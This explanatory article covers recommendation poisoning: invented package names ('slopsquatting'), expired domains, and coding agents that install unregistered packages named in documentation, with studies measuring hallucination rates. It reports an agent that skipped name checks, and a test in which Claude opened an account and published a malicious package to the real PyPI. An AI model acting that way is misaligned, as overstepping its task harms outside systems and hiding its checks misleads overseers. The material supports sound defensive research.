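# Malicious links, packages and commands recommended by AI assistants

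## How assistants choose what to recommend, and where attackers can interfere

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often answer practical questions with a web address to open, software to install or a command to paste. Recommendation poisoning means arranging names or content so that an assistant recommends something that serves an attacker. The attacker only needs to control what the recommendation leads to, and does not have to break into the assistant or the user's computer.

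Software developers are an obvious target because they routinely install other people's code by name. For example, a developer might ask an assistant which package reads tables from PDF files.

### From the question to running code

A package is reusable code that a developer installs by name, and a registry is a public catalogue of packages. Python programmers mostly use the registry PyPI, which held 912,665 packages in July 2026 according to *Package name prefixes* (2026). JavaScript programmers use npm, which held 4.26 million.

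The assistant replies to the PDF question with a package name and, usually, an install command, `pip install <name>` for Python or `npm install <name>` for JavaScript. The developer pastes the command into a terminal. The installer looks the name up in the registry, downloads what the name's current owner has published there, and then downloads everything that package depends on. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 third-party packages and 39 maintainers.

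The package name determines which code gets installed. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) points out that package managers accept whatever the user types. If a developer wants a PDF library but types a name that a stranger registered last week, the developer gets the stranger's code, and the installation can look as successful as that of a good library.

Installing a package can also run code from it. Some packages need preparation on the user's machine, such as compiling a component, so installers have long let packages run scripts during installation. These scripts have the permissions of whoever typed the command and can read that person's files and access keys. According to *Secure installs*, a page in the official documentation for Python's installer, pip, the default behaviour "involves running arbitrary code from distributions"; stricter settings exist, but the user has to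 turn them on. npm also ran such scripts automatically until July 2026. Since version 12, a dependency's install scripts run only if the user has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). A malicious package can still run its code later, when the developer's program first loads it.

Other recommendations work in much the same way. Whoever holds a domain, the name in a web address, decides what visitors see. An agent is an assistant that can run commands as well as answer. It can install skills, which are add-ons made of instructions and code, from a marketplace. Some commands bypass registries by fetching a script from a web address and running it immediately.

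### Who gets to own a name

PyPI, RubyGems, Rust's crates.io and several other registries each keep a single global pool of names and give a name to the first person who claims it, according to *Package management namespaces* (2026). That person needs no connection to what the name suggests. *Package name prefixes* notes that the `google` and `aws` packages on crates.io belong to individuals with no connection to Google or Amazon Web Services.

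Obvious package names were also taken early, so reliable libraries often have odd ones. Python's main imaging library is called `pillow` because its predecessor, PIL, was abandoned and PyPI does not reuse names. A newcomer can therefore tell little about a package from whether its name looks right.

Domain names are also generally registered first-come, first-served, according to *About Lost Domain Names*, a help page from ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system. If an owner lets a domain lapse, it eventually becomes available for registration again on the same terms (ICANN, *Domain name renewal expiration FAQs*, 2018).

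Several registries have tried to tie names to publishers. Since 2014, npm has offered scopes, which are prefixes that identify the organisation publishing a package, such as `@babel` in `@babel/core`. Scopes are optional, and 63% of npm's packages don't have one. Maven Central, the main Java registry, asks publishers to prove that they control a matching domain, but domains can expire and be bought by someone else. In January 2024 the security firm Oversecured examined 33,938 domains behind Maven names and found that 6,170 of them, about 18%, had expired or were for sale. Maven's operator responded by disabling accounts tied to expired domains.

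Python's developers accepted a different scheme at the end of June 2026. An organisation can apply to reserve a prefix on PyPI. If Google held `google-cloud-`, for example, nobody else could publish a new package under that prefix without Google's authorisation. The proposal's four example prefixes cover about 2,000 packages, a small fraction of the registry, and existing packages keep their names. A compulsory scheme would be far more disruptive, because existing tutorials, scripts and dependency lists use the old names.

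### Four sources of a recommendation

The name an assistant recommends can come from what the model learned in training, from pages it retrieves, from saved memory about the user, or from a marketplace's own search, and a single answer may draw on more than one of these. Whatever the source of the name, its owner determines what the developer receives.

With no search tool, a model answers the PDF question from patterns in its training data, and familiar names have an advantage. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that did not name the library to use. NumPy, a very popular package for numerical work, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries across the whole set, close to the 34 in the reference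 solutions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The models' stated rankings of libraries were also a poor guide to which libraries they used in code.

When the training data contain no good match, a model can produce a plausible package name for a package that doesn't exist. Researchers call this package hallucination, and its frequency varies greatly between models. A model may also recommend a name that deserved its good reputation when the training data were collected but has since changed owners.

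Retrieval means fetching documents or search results for the model to use in its answer. It can correct an outdated or invented name, but it also makes the answer depend on which pages the search returns, and anyone can publish a page. A coding agent also retrieves files from the project it is working on, such as the README, the introductory document that usually contains the installation instructions.

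Some assistants also save notes between conversations, for instance that a user writes Python or that her employer has standardised on a certain PDF library. The assistant may then recommend that library in answer to the question about tables, even if the user never mentions it. A note planted by an attacker can likewise affect later answers, long after the page or conversation it came from has gone.

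Finally, an agent may pass the question to a marketplace's own search and choose from the results. The marketplace's ranking then determines which candidates the model sees. Registry search suggests how loose that ranking can be. According to *Package name prefixes*, a RubyGems search for `jekyll`, a tool for building websites, returns popular related packages mixed with anything else that mentions the word. Publishers write some of the text that the search matches, including names and descriptions.

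Anyone investigating a bad recommendation has to find out which source produced it, because each source needs a different fix. Clearing a planted memory won't remove a misleading search result, for example, and retraining the model won't remove either.

### Three kinds of attack

Attackers interfere in three ways: they register a name nobody owns, take over a name that was once safe, or write content to steer the assistant.

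Registering unowned names is much older than AI assistants. Typosquatting began with domains, where someone registers a misspelling of a popular address and waits for people to type it by mistake. In 2016 Nikolai Tschacher, then a student, tried this with packages for his bachelor's thesis. According to *Typosquatting in package managers*, his misspelled packages ran on more than 17,000 machines across PyPI, npm and RubyGems, about half of them with administrator rights.

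In June 2023 Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Vulcan Cyber, put common programming questions to GPT-3.5 and found that it often recommended packages nobody had published (*Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, Lanyado, 2023). An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of these names and, unlike in typosquatting, doesn't need the user to mistype anything. In Lanyado's demonstration, ChatGPT suggested a nonexistent package for connecting a JavaScript program to a database, and he published a harmless package under that name. A simulated user then asked a similar question, received the same name and installed the package, which sent the machine's name back to Lanyado.

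Lanyado argued that the familiar tricks are "suspicious and already detectable", whereas an invented name need not resemble any known package. The user makes no typing error, and a filter that looks for misspellings of popular names may not catch the invented one.

The practice got its current name, "slopsquatting", in April 2025, in a conversation between Seth Larson, developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, and Andrew Nesbitt, who created the package index Ecosyste.ms. Nesbitt said it needed a good name, Larson suggested this one, and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon, where it caught on. The word combines "slop", slang for careless AI output, with "typosquatting". Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, credited Larson with coining the term and Nesbitt with popularising it.

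Checking that a package name exists is a defence only until somebody registers the name. Once an attacker has published a package under it, the name passes the check and the installation succeeds, which Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) call "the illusion of verification" in *Package Hallucinations*. Attackers can also give the package a convincing README, documentation and source repository, which may mislead a developer who looks further.

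In the second kind of attack, the assistant recommends a real name that was trustworthy until it changed hands. TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names* describes a domain that had belonged to an arts charity and had been linked to by the BBC, CNN and Bloomberg. The charity closed, the domain expired, and a new owner filled the site with gambling content, which ChatGPT then cited. Any trust that the old links conferred now benefited the new owner. The same problem arises when a package maintainer's account passes to someone else. A name's long history can make the problem worse by reassuring people who check it.

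Attackers can steer an assistant by adding content to a website they don't own. In another case from TechRadar, someone hacked the website of a working law practice and added a page recommending British casinos. The lawyer still owned the domain, so an ownership check would have found nothing wrong. The added content can be an ordinary-looking recommendation like this one, placed where an assistant's search will find it. It can also be a prompt injection, which is text that a model reads and obeys as if it were an instruction from its user.

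Real attacks can combine these kinds. *YUL* (2026), which presents a tool for checking the dependency versions that coding agents write into a project, cites earlier work on malicious skills that steer an agent towards a package the attacker controls. The attacker may have newly registered the package's name or taken over an existing one.

### When the agent installs the package itself

In the PDF example so far, a person has had to act on the assistant's answer before anything was installed. Bagmar and Saraf use the term "install gap" for the absence of any check between a package being named in documentation and its code running on a developer's machine. They argue that the gap has been survivable because developers glance at a command before running it and sometimes notice a misspelling or an unfamiliar address. Those glances may not have caught much, since Tschacher reached 17,000 machines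 years before coding agents existed. But they gave developers a chance to notice a problem, which a coding agent can remove.

When a developer asks an agent to set up a project, the agent reads the project's files, finds the install command in the documentation, downloads the packages from a registry and runs their code with the developer's permissions. The developer relies on the agent and the agent relies on the documentation, so nobody checks whether the package's name, source and version match what the developer intended.

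Bagmar and Saraf tested agents in that position using twelve projects whose setup files pointed to a wrong package name, an untrusted source or a version with known flaws. They ran the projects through nine pairings of a model with a harness, the program that executes the model's commands and manages its permissions. Most pairings avoided or flagged the wrong names, but nearly all installed from untrusted sources. With the same model, agents detected one untrusted-source attack in 10 of 10 runs under one harness and 9 of 30 under another, while the second harness did better on a variant of the attack. Testing the model alone would have missed both results. One agent installed a misspelled package and, when the researchers later asked whether it had verified the name, fully described the checks it had skipped.

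None of the four harnesses automatically verified names, sources or versions. Claude Code asked the user to approve each command, while the other three executed commands immediately in the modes tested. An approval prompt lets the user reject a command, but the command doesn't show who owns the name in it.

Agents already make these choices in large numbers. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub projects, from 33,596 code changes proposed by agents and 6,618 by people. A maintainer may review a proposal before accepting it, but by then the agent may have installed the package to run its tests. Agents can also contact a web address before the user sees it. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes agents that compose an address and then send requests to it. If the agent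 invented the domain, whoever has registered it can receive the user's data.

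## Measuring how often models invent package names

Researchers measure how often models invent package names with the package hallucination rate, the share of the package names a model gives that do not exist in the relevant registry. Published rates range from under 2% to almost 99%. Much of that range comes from which models the researchers tested, how they extracted the names and what they compared them with.

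### From programming tasks to a rate

A measurement starts with a set of programming tasks. Spracklen and colleagues, whose approach several later studies followed, took half of their tasks from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the other half, they had a language model turn descriptions of popular packages into requests for code that would do the same job. This gave about 19,200 tasks each for Python and JavaScript.

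The researchers then give every task to every model and store the answers. They also record settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

Package names are hard to extract from the answers. An install command names the package, but Spracklen and colleagues found install commands in only about 7% of the output. Most code just imports modules, the pieces that a package contains, and a module can have a different name from its package. Python programmers install `pillow`, for example, but write `import PIL`. Spracklen and colleagues therefore showed each model the code it had just written and asked which packages the code needed, then showed it the original task and asked which packages would help. Users ask similar questions when a program fails because something is missing.

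The last step is to compare the names with the registry. Spracklen and colleagues used lists of the packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024 and counted any name missing from them as invented. This method counts an invented name as real if somebody had already registered it, so they describe their results as a lower bound. Later researchers found other errors that raise the measured rate.

### One set of answers, several rates

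Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, define two versions of the rate. The pooled rate, which they call micro, combines the names from all prompts:

pooled rate = invented names ÷ all names given

The per-prompt rate, which they call macro, takes the invented share for each prompt and averages the shares:

per-prompt rate = sum of the prompts' invented shares ÷ number of prompts

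Suppose a model answers two prompts, one with a long list of packages and one with a short list.

| Prompt | Names given | Invented names | Invented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Second | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The pooled rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The per-prompt rate is the average of 50% and 0%, or 25%. Long lists count for more in the pooled rate, so it is higher than the per-prompt rate when a model invents a larger share of the names in its longer answers. Djire and colleagues found the widest gap in a small Qwen model on Rust tasks, with a pooled rate of 63.1% and a per-prompt rate of 39.8%. That model gave nearly 11 names per prompt.

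A third measure is the share of answers that contain at least one invented name, which is 50% in the example. This measure most closely reflects how often a user encounters an invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports it alongside the pooled rate.

Answers that name no packages affect the measures differently. If the model in the example answers a third prompt without naming any package, the pooled rate stays at 40%. Djire and colleagues score an empty answer as zero, so the per-prompt rate falls to about 17%. The share of answers with an invented name falls to 33%. A model can therefore improve its score on those last two measures by declining to answer.

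A model can also improve on all three measures by naming only a few famous packages, whether or not they suit the task. To catch this, Djire and colleagues add a utility score, which is higher when a model gives names that are both real and relevant. They judge relevance by how closely a package's official description resembles that of the package behind the task, so the score may undervalue a good but unusual choice.

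### The first large study

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on Python and 14 of those on JavaScript, and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The models wrote 576,000 code samples and gave 2.23 million package names, counting repeats. Of these, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist, including 205,474 distinct names. The 19.7% is a share of package names, not of code samples.

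The three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 series, invented an average of 5.2% of the package names they gave, against 21.7% for the 13 open models. Those averages weight each model's result in each language equally, while the overall rate of 19.7% pools all the names. Pooling the counts that Spracklen and colleagues give for each model yields rates of 5.1% for the commercial models and 22.8% for the open ones. The open models supplied about 83% of all package names, so the overall rate mostly reflects their results. Rates for a single model and language ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo on Python to 35.71% for CodeLlama 7B on JavaScript.

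Lanyado had earlier reported much higher rates for two of the same models, 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4. Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% and 4.05% on Python. A gap this large probably comes mostly from differences in method.

Temperature and the recency of the topic also affected how often models invented package names. The GPT models' rates rose slightly as the temperature went from 0 to 1 and sharply after that, with GPT-3.5 reaching 31.8% at the maximum of 2. Most models run at 0.7 to 1 by default. Rates were about 10% higher for questions about topics from the previous year than for questions about older topics.

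Most of the invented Python names were not misspellings of real ones. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package name, and 48.6% differed from the nearest one by six characters or more. This supports Lanyado's point that a filter for misspelled names would miss many invented ones. Some of the invented Python names (8.7%) belonged to real JavaScript packages. Only 133 names (0.17%) belonged to packages that had disappeared from PyPI.

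### Why repetition matters more than the average

An attacker has to register an invented package name before the victim's assistant recommends it, so the attacker needs names that models will invent again. A model that seldom invents names but always invents the same one is therefore more useful to an attacker than a model that often invents names but never repeats one.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and reran each one ten times. The same invented name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts, more than once for 58%, and never for 39%. Models therefore repeat many invented names consistently enough that an attacker can find them with a few queries.

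These percentages cover only Python, four models, and prompts that had already produced an invented package name. The test also repeated each prompt word for word, whereas real users would vary the wording. In the main experiment, the models listed packages at a temperature of 0.01, which makes answers almost identical from run to run. If the repeat test used that setting, it caused some of the repetition, and users of an ordinary chat assistant would see less.

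A name that several models invent is an even better target, because an attacker who registers it can reach the users of all those models. Such names were uncommon in 2024, when only one model invented each of 81% of the distinct names.

### Newer models

In April 2026 Churilov put the same tasks, slightly under 40,000 in all, to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers.

| Model | Invented share of names (pooled) | Answers with an invented name | Answers with no usable code |
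|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The differences in pooled rate among the last three could be due to chance. GPT-5.4-mini ranks last on the pooled rate but first on the share of answers, largely because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the tasks. Churilov set it to minimal reasoning to save money, so its results may not represent the model at normal settings.

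Churilov concludes that these models invent package names about as often as the best commercial models of 2024, and that the gap between the best open and commercial models has closed. The claim about open models rests on only one, DeepSeek V3.2. The comparison with 2024 needs care because the two studies extracted names differently. Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models to list packages, whereas Churilov took them from the import statements and install commands in a single answer. Churilov also compares Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 3.63%, which covers both languages, with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, which covers only Python. Haiku's rate on Python was 4.38%. The tasks had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates. The results are good evidence that models still invent a few per cent of package names,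 but weak evidence about whether models have improved.

Some patterns reversed between the two studies. All five newer models invented package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, while the 2024 models averaged 15.8% in Python and 21.3% in JavaScript. The newer models also did worse on tasks derived from package descriptions than on Stack Overflow questions, whereas in the 2024 Python tests, 15 of the 16 models did worse on the Stack Overflow questions. A rate measured on one set of tasks therefore may not hold for another.

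Hostile prompts change the rate far more. When Djire and colleagues told models to install and use a package that didn't exist, Mistral 7B's rate on Python rose from 12.4% to 65.6%. Such prompts test whether a model will contradict its user, so their results don't belong in the same average as results from ordinary questions.

Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 times (42%) that a model gave an invented name. An attacker who compared several models could therefore find a small group of names that covers a large share of the inventions. Outsiders can't register all of them, because registries block some names and reserve others. When the security company Socket reviewed the 16 JavaScript names, outsiders could register 12 of them.

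Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies produce the same wrong package name. The models learn from much the same public tutorials and forum posts, some of which call a package by an informal name or by the name of one of its modules. They may also apply a real naming convention to a package that never existed. Training by one company wouldn't remove either cause from other companies' models.

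### Real names counted as inventions

Earlier versions of Churilov's study, which other accounts may still quote, gave 127 shared names and rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. A revision in November 2026 replaced these figures to correct counting errors. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. The largest group removed was 189 correct import statements in which the module's name differed from the package's name, as with `PIL` and `pillow`. Another 51 mentions were of packages that already existed when the model answered, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Correct imports had also produced 26 of the 127 shared names.

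A related error concerns the standard library, the modules that come with a programming language, such as Python's `os`, `math` and `json`. Nobody needs to install them, so checking names against PyPI alone can wrongly count them as invented. Djire and colleagues calculated the rates with and without standard-library modules in their registry lists. For eight small models on Python, leaving the modules out raised the average rate from 24.7% to 32.3%, an overstatement of 7.6 percentage points. The largest overstatement, 9.4 points, occurred when the models reviewed and revised their own lists. In Ruby, the overstatement never exceeded 2.5 points.

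The error can also change which method looks best. Without the correction, self-review (28.4%) did worse than having the model choose its most likely word at every step (27.4%). With the correction, self-review did slightly better (19.0% versus 19.3%), although that difference is within the variation between runs.

Subtracting 9.4 points from an older result would not correct it, because the size of the error depends on how a study extracts package names and how often its models list built-in modules. GPT-4 Turbo's entire Python rate in 2024 was 3.59%, so it could not have included an error that large. Churilov checked for standard-library modules among the names counted as invented and found none. Each study therefore has to make its own check.

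The problem is worse in Rust, a language that programmers often use for operating systems and browsers. Rust packages are called crates. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave six models 2,794 tasks and extracted 48,494 crate names from the resulting code. Of these names, 10,779 (22.23%) matched no known crate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.18%, and Claude 4 Opus had the highest, 26.90%.

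Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on Python and JavaScript was 4.77%. Models have been trained on much less Rust than Python or JavaScript, which may explain part of the difference. The method also explains part of it. Zheng and colleagues found that about 45% of the supposedly invented names were real modules, many from Rust's standard library, which the code referred to without specifying where they came from. Removing them would leave a rate of roughly 12%. Five of the ten most common "crates", counting both those removed and those remaining, also look like ordinary Rust type names with a stray letter attached, which suggests that the extraction program misread a formatting character. If so, the true rate is even lower.

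Neither temperature nor model size significantly changed the Rust rate, which would be consistent with the count largely reflecting how Rust code refers to its own library. Djire and colleagues did find a large effect of size, but they asked models to list crates instead of taking the names from code. Their Rust rate was 63.1% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and 33.7% for one with 3 billion.

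An install command downloads the package it names, but Rust downloads an external crate named in code only if the developer also lists it in a separate file, `Cargo.toml`. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat their rate of invented crate names as a sign of confusion about dependencies, and don't claim that each invented name would lead to an installation.

### Small models standing in for current ones

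Install commands are closer to the moment of harm because running one downloads the package. *Secure or Suspect?* (Haque, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models invent packages in these commands for the language Go. A Go package's name is usually the web address of its code, often on GitHub, and a command such as `go get` fetches the code from that address. The researchers collected about 8,000 prompts, asked models for the commands and counted a package as invented if its address didn't respond. This test can be wrong in both directions, since a private project may not respond to outside requests and a working address may not hold a Go package.

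The study was mainly about quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. Haque and colleagues found that lower precision generally increased the share of packages that were invented. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, invented 40.60% of its packages on Stack Overflow questions at full precision and 43.04% at 8 bits per number. On a set of short programming exercises, its rate rose from 53.58% at full precision to 98.78% at 4 bits. The 7-billion-parameter model was an exception, as its rate on the Stack Overflow questions fell from 34.00% to 10.21% at 4 bits.

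These figures are relevant to someone who runs a small compressed model on a laptop, but they don't describe large commercial assistants, because the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters. The same is true of the results from Djire and colleagues, who tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found pooled rates from 16.1% to 47.9%. They chose small models partly because these invent more names, which makes them a harder test for defences.

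Compression may also have affected the 2024 gap between commercial and open models. Spracklen and colleagues ran the open models in quantized form because they considered the effect on accuracy negligible and wanted to match what users can run at home. The open models were also fairly small, and none of the single-network ones had more than 34 billion parameters. The study therefore compared OpenAI's hosted models with small, compressed open ones, and a large open model at full precision might have done better.

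Even Churilov's five models are no longer the newest, and two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, are the cheaper members of their families. The main rates here all come from models that answered from memory. An assistant that can search a registry might invent far fewer names, depending on the search. When Djire and colleagues gave their small models retrieved package information, rates fell in three languages but rose by an average of 12.7 percentage points in JavaScript.

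### The date of the registry copy

Researchers check the names a model recommends against a copy of the package registry, and the date of that copy affects the result because registries gain new packages every day. If the copy is older than the model's answers, it lacks packages added in between, and researchers count those real names as invented. A newer copy may include names that somebody registered after a model invented them, which researchers then count as real. This second error grows as attackers register more invented names.

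According to Djire and colleagues, Krishna and colleagues (2025) proposed checking names against time-aware registries. Under a time-aware definition, a name counts as invented if the package did not exist at the relevant date, even if the registry lists it today.

Churilov's revision puts this into practice by checking whether each package existed when the model gave its answer. Churilov looked up each candidate name in the live registry by two separate methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as absent only if all the checks agreed. For names that did exist, Churilov compared the package's creation date with the time of the answer. The earlier versions had relied on lists from 2025, and 161 of the names they had classed as invented belonged to packages that already existed in April 2026. Another 25 had been invented, but somebody had registered them by November, so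 a simple registry lookup that month would have made them all look genuine.

This rule still misses some inventions. If somebody registered a name after a model's training ended but before April 2026, the name counts as real even though the model could not have learned it from the registry. To measure how often models make names up, a researcher would need to check them against the registry as it stood when training ended. The risk to a user depends more on the registry at the time of the answer, which determines whether the install command fails or downloads a stranger's code.

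## What happens when someone registers a name that assistants already suggest

A hallucination rate does not measure whether anyone installs the invented package, so several researchers have tested this by registering such names themselves and publishing harmless packages under them. Their evidence is download counts, or messages that the packages sent back from the machines that ran them. Both can overstate how many users installed a package, because security companies automatically scan new packages, and mirrors, which are servers that keep a copy of a registry, download them too.

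### The huggingface-cli downloads

After his 2023 demonstration, Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models, covering Python, Node.js, Go, .NET and Ruby. The answers repeatedly included invented package names, such as `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, offers its command-line tool under a different package name. In January 2024 Lanyado published a harmless package as `huggingface-cli`, and it received about 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*.

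Willison gives only the total number of downloads, not how many came from scanners, but a later npm experiment allows a rough estimate. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found that a package nobody wants typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and scanners, and then none (Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*). If PyPI behaved the same way, those first-day downloads would account for well under 1% of Lanyado's total, which averaged about 330 downloads a day.

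PyPI may differ, though, because it has its own mirrors and scanners, and some of them may download the same package many times. The comparison makes it unlikely that a single wave of scanning produced the 30,000 downloads, but it doesn't show how many came from automated systems.

The download total also doesn't measure how many people installed the package. Companies often use build servers, which rebuild a program whenever its code changes and may download every dependency again. A few projects that listed the wrong name could therefore have produced thousands of downloads. Some developers may also have guessed the name without asking an assistant, since it is an obvious one for a Hugging Face command-line tool.

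The count is good evidence that an attacker who held this name could have reached many machines, but much weaker evidence of how many the attacker would have reached through an assistant's suggestion.

### A command copied from skill to skill

On 17 October 2025, somebody added 47 skills written by a language model to a public collection on GitHub, apparently without reviewing them. At least two of the skills contained instructions for agents to run `react-codeshift`, a package that did not exist. Eriksen thinks the model blended the names of two real tools for rewriting code automatically, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

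The skills used npx, a program included with npm that downloads and runs a package in one step. npx asks for confirmation before downloading a package that isn't already on the machine, but it shows little more than the package's name. Eriksen expects agents and most people to say yes.

Other developers then copied the skills. By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name on npm, 237 repositories contained the command. About 100 were direct copies of the collection, with the file still in its original place. One user had put it in more than 30 of their own repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. None of the 237 was a major project.

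Eriksen's package was empty. npm recorded about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for an unwanted package, and 12 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes those 12 to agents following the skills, because an unwanted package would normally get none in that period.

This is plausible, but 12 downloads are weak evidence. The npm count does not identify the program that made each request, so some downloads could have come from a developer who pasted the command from a skill, or from a scanner that ran late. The expectation of zero downloads after the first day is also a rule of thumb, and a small departure from it could have other causes.

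The way the name spread matters more than the number of downloads. An attacker who registers an invented name normally relies on models inventing it again, which they often do. In this case a model had to invent the name only once, because people spread it by copying files that contained it. An agent that later ran the command would have been following instructions in a document, so even a model that never invented a package name could have installed this one.

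The number of copies did not predict the number of installations well. The 237 repositories led to two or three downloads a day, about a hundredth of the daily average for `huggingface-cli`.

### Install commands in companies' own documentation

Website owners can describe their sites for AI systems in a file called llms.txt, and some add a longer version, llms-full.txt. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in September 2024. Software companies often use the file to give agents instructions for installing their products.

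In August 2026, the press reported on a study of these files by Pandex, an Israeli startup. The researchers searched 6,214 working domains of large technology companies, Fortune 500 companies and defence contractors, and found 8,265 of the files. The security expert Schneier (2026) writes in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that 120 of them, each on a different site, pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Those 120 sites make up about 1.9% of the domains scanned. Heaton (2026) writes in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* that the 120 files contained 227 install commands.

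The published figures differ slightly. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives 8,565 files and 237 references to packages. One of the two file counts may be a misprint. The 227 and the 237 may be counts of different things, since a reference isn't necessarily an install command.

The researchers registered a handful of the unclaimed names and published packages for Python and Node.js that contacted Pandex's server when they ran. The first message arrived after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware. Within an hour, one came from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups.

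The packages also recorded the chain of programs that led to the installer running. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes appeared in these records. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research did not respond to requests for comment before publication.

Such messages are stronger evidence than downloads because they show that the code ran. A mirror downloads a package only to store it, so it would never have sent one.

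Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an incident, documented by Anthropic, that began during a test of Claude. Claude found a document telling developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It then created an email address, opened an account and published a malicious package under that name on the real registry. In about an hour, 15 systems outside the test downloaded it. One was a security company's scanner that routinely installs PyPI packages to analyse them.

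A quick response to a new package therefore doesn't prove that an agent followed a document. Pandex's process records largely rule out an ordinary scanner for the installations where they name a coding agent. They leave other things open:

- The published accounts don't say how many of the few dozen messages came with a record naming an agent, or how many separate companies and machines sent them.
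- A process record shows that an agent started the installer, but not whether a person had approved the command first.
- The agent may have found the command somewhere other than llms.txt, such as the company's ordinary documentation.

The last possibility is a real one, because agents seem to ignore most llms.txt files. In a study of 137,210 domains by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, nobody had requested 97% of the files, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). But Common Crawl, which archives the web, analysed 584,107 llms.txt files and found that about two thirds came from templates. Wix, a website builder, accounted for 41% of the total. Documentation for software developers may attract far more agents than a typical Wix site. Even so, a company that corrected its llms.txt file but left the same command on its other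 pages might not have solved the problem.

### Why no model has to invent the name

In the llms.txt study, the mistake was already in the document, so an agent could have copied every one of these commands correctly and still installed a stranger's package, although the study is sometimes described as being about hallucination.

Instructions can end up naming unregistered packages for ordinary reasons. A writer misspells a package name or pastes a command from another project. A company documents a package before publishing it, then publishes it under a different name. Packages move or disappear while the instructions stay the same. Some of the unregistered names were domains, including expired ones. Whoever registered such a domain next would control any script that a document told readers to download from it.

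A model can still be the original source of the error. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists "hallucinated documentation" among the possible causes, alongside human error and abandoned packages. Common Crawl found traces of a chat assistant in 1.43% of the files it analysed, most often an unfilled placeholder such as "[Insert company name]". It is unknown how many of Pandex's unregistered names began as a model's error.

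Alon Hertz, one of the Pandex researchers, contrasts this problem with prompt injection, in which someone deliberately plants a hostile instruction. Here the instruction can be harmless and come from a real company, and it becomes dangerous only when someone else registers the name it mentions. A document can therefore pass a careful review when it is published and become dangerous a year later without anyone editing it.

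Hertz also argues that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth", and that the people supervising them do the same. The people at risk often can't fix the error themselves, because the software company controls the document and its customers run the code.

### How often a request leads to the wrong code

The field cases show that people and agents install such packages, but not how often. For example, nobody knows how many times an agent read one of Pandex's commands and did not run it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled tests, which can measure a rate. The tests covered repositories on GitHub, where developers publish source code, and skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the personal assistant OpenClaw and some related programs.

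A GitHub address contains the names of both the owner and the project. People tend to remember only the project, so an assistant that has to fetch it must work out the owner. Spira and colleagues asked six models for the command to copy each of 15 projects, repeating each request 100 times per model. The models invented or misattributed the address in 92.4% of answers for ten projects created in 2025, compared with 0.9% for five famous projects created between 2013 and 2018.

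Models invent only a few per cent of package names in tests such as Churilov's, but there a model writing code can choose a package it knows. In Spira and colleagues' tests, the user named the project, and the model had to supply an owner it had probably never seen. Spira and colleagues attribute the gap between old and new projects to training data, because the models got a recent project right only if it was older than their training cutoff. If so, newer models will know these ten projects but have the same trouble with projects released after their own cutoff.

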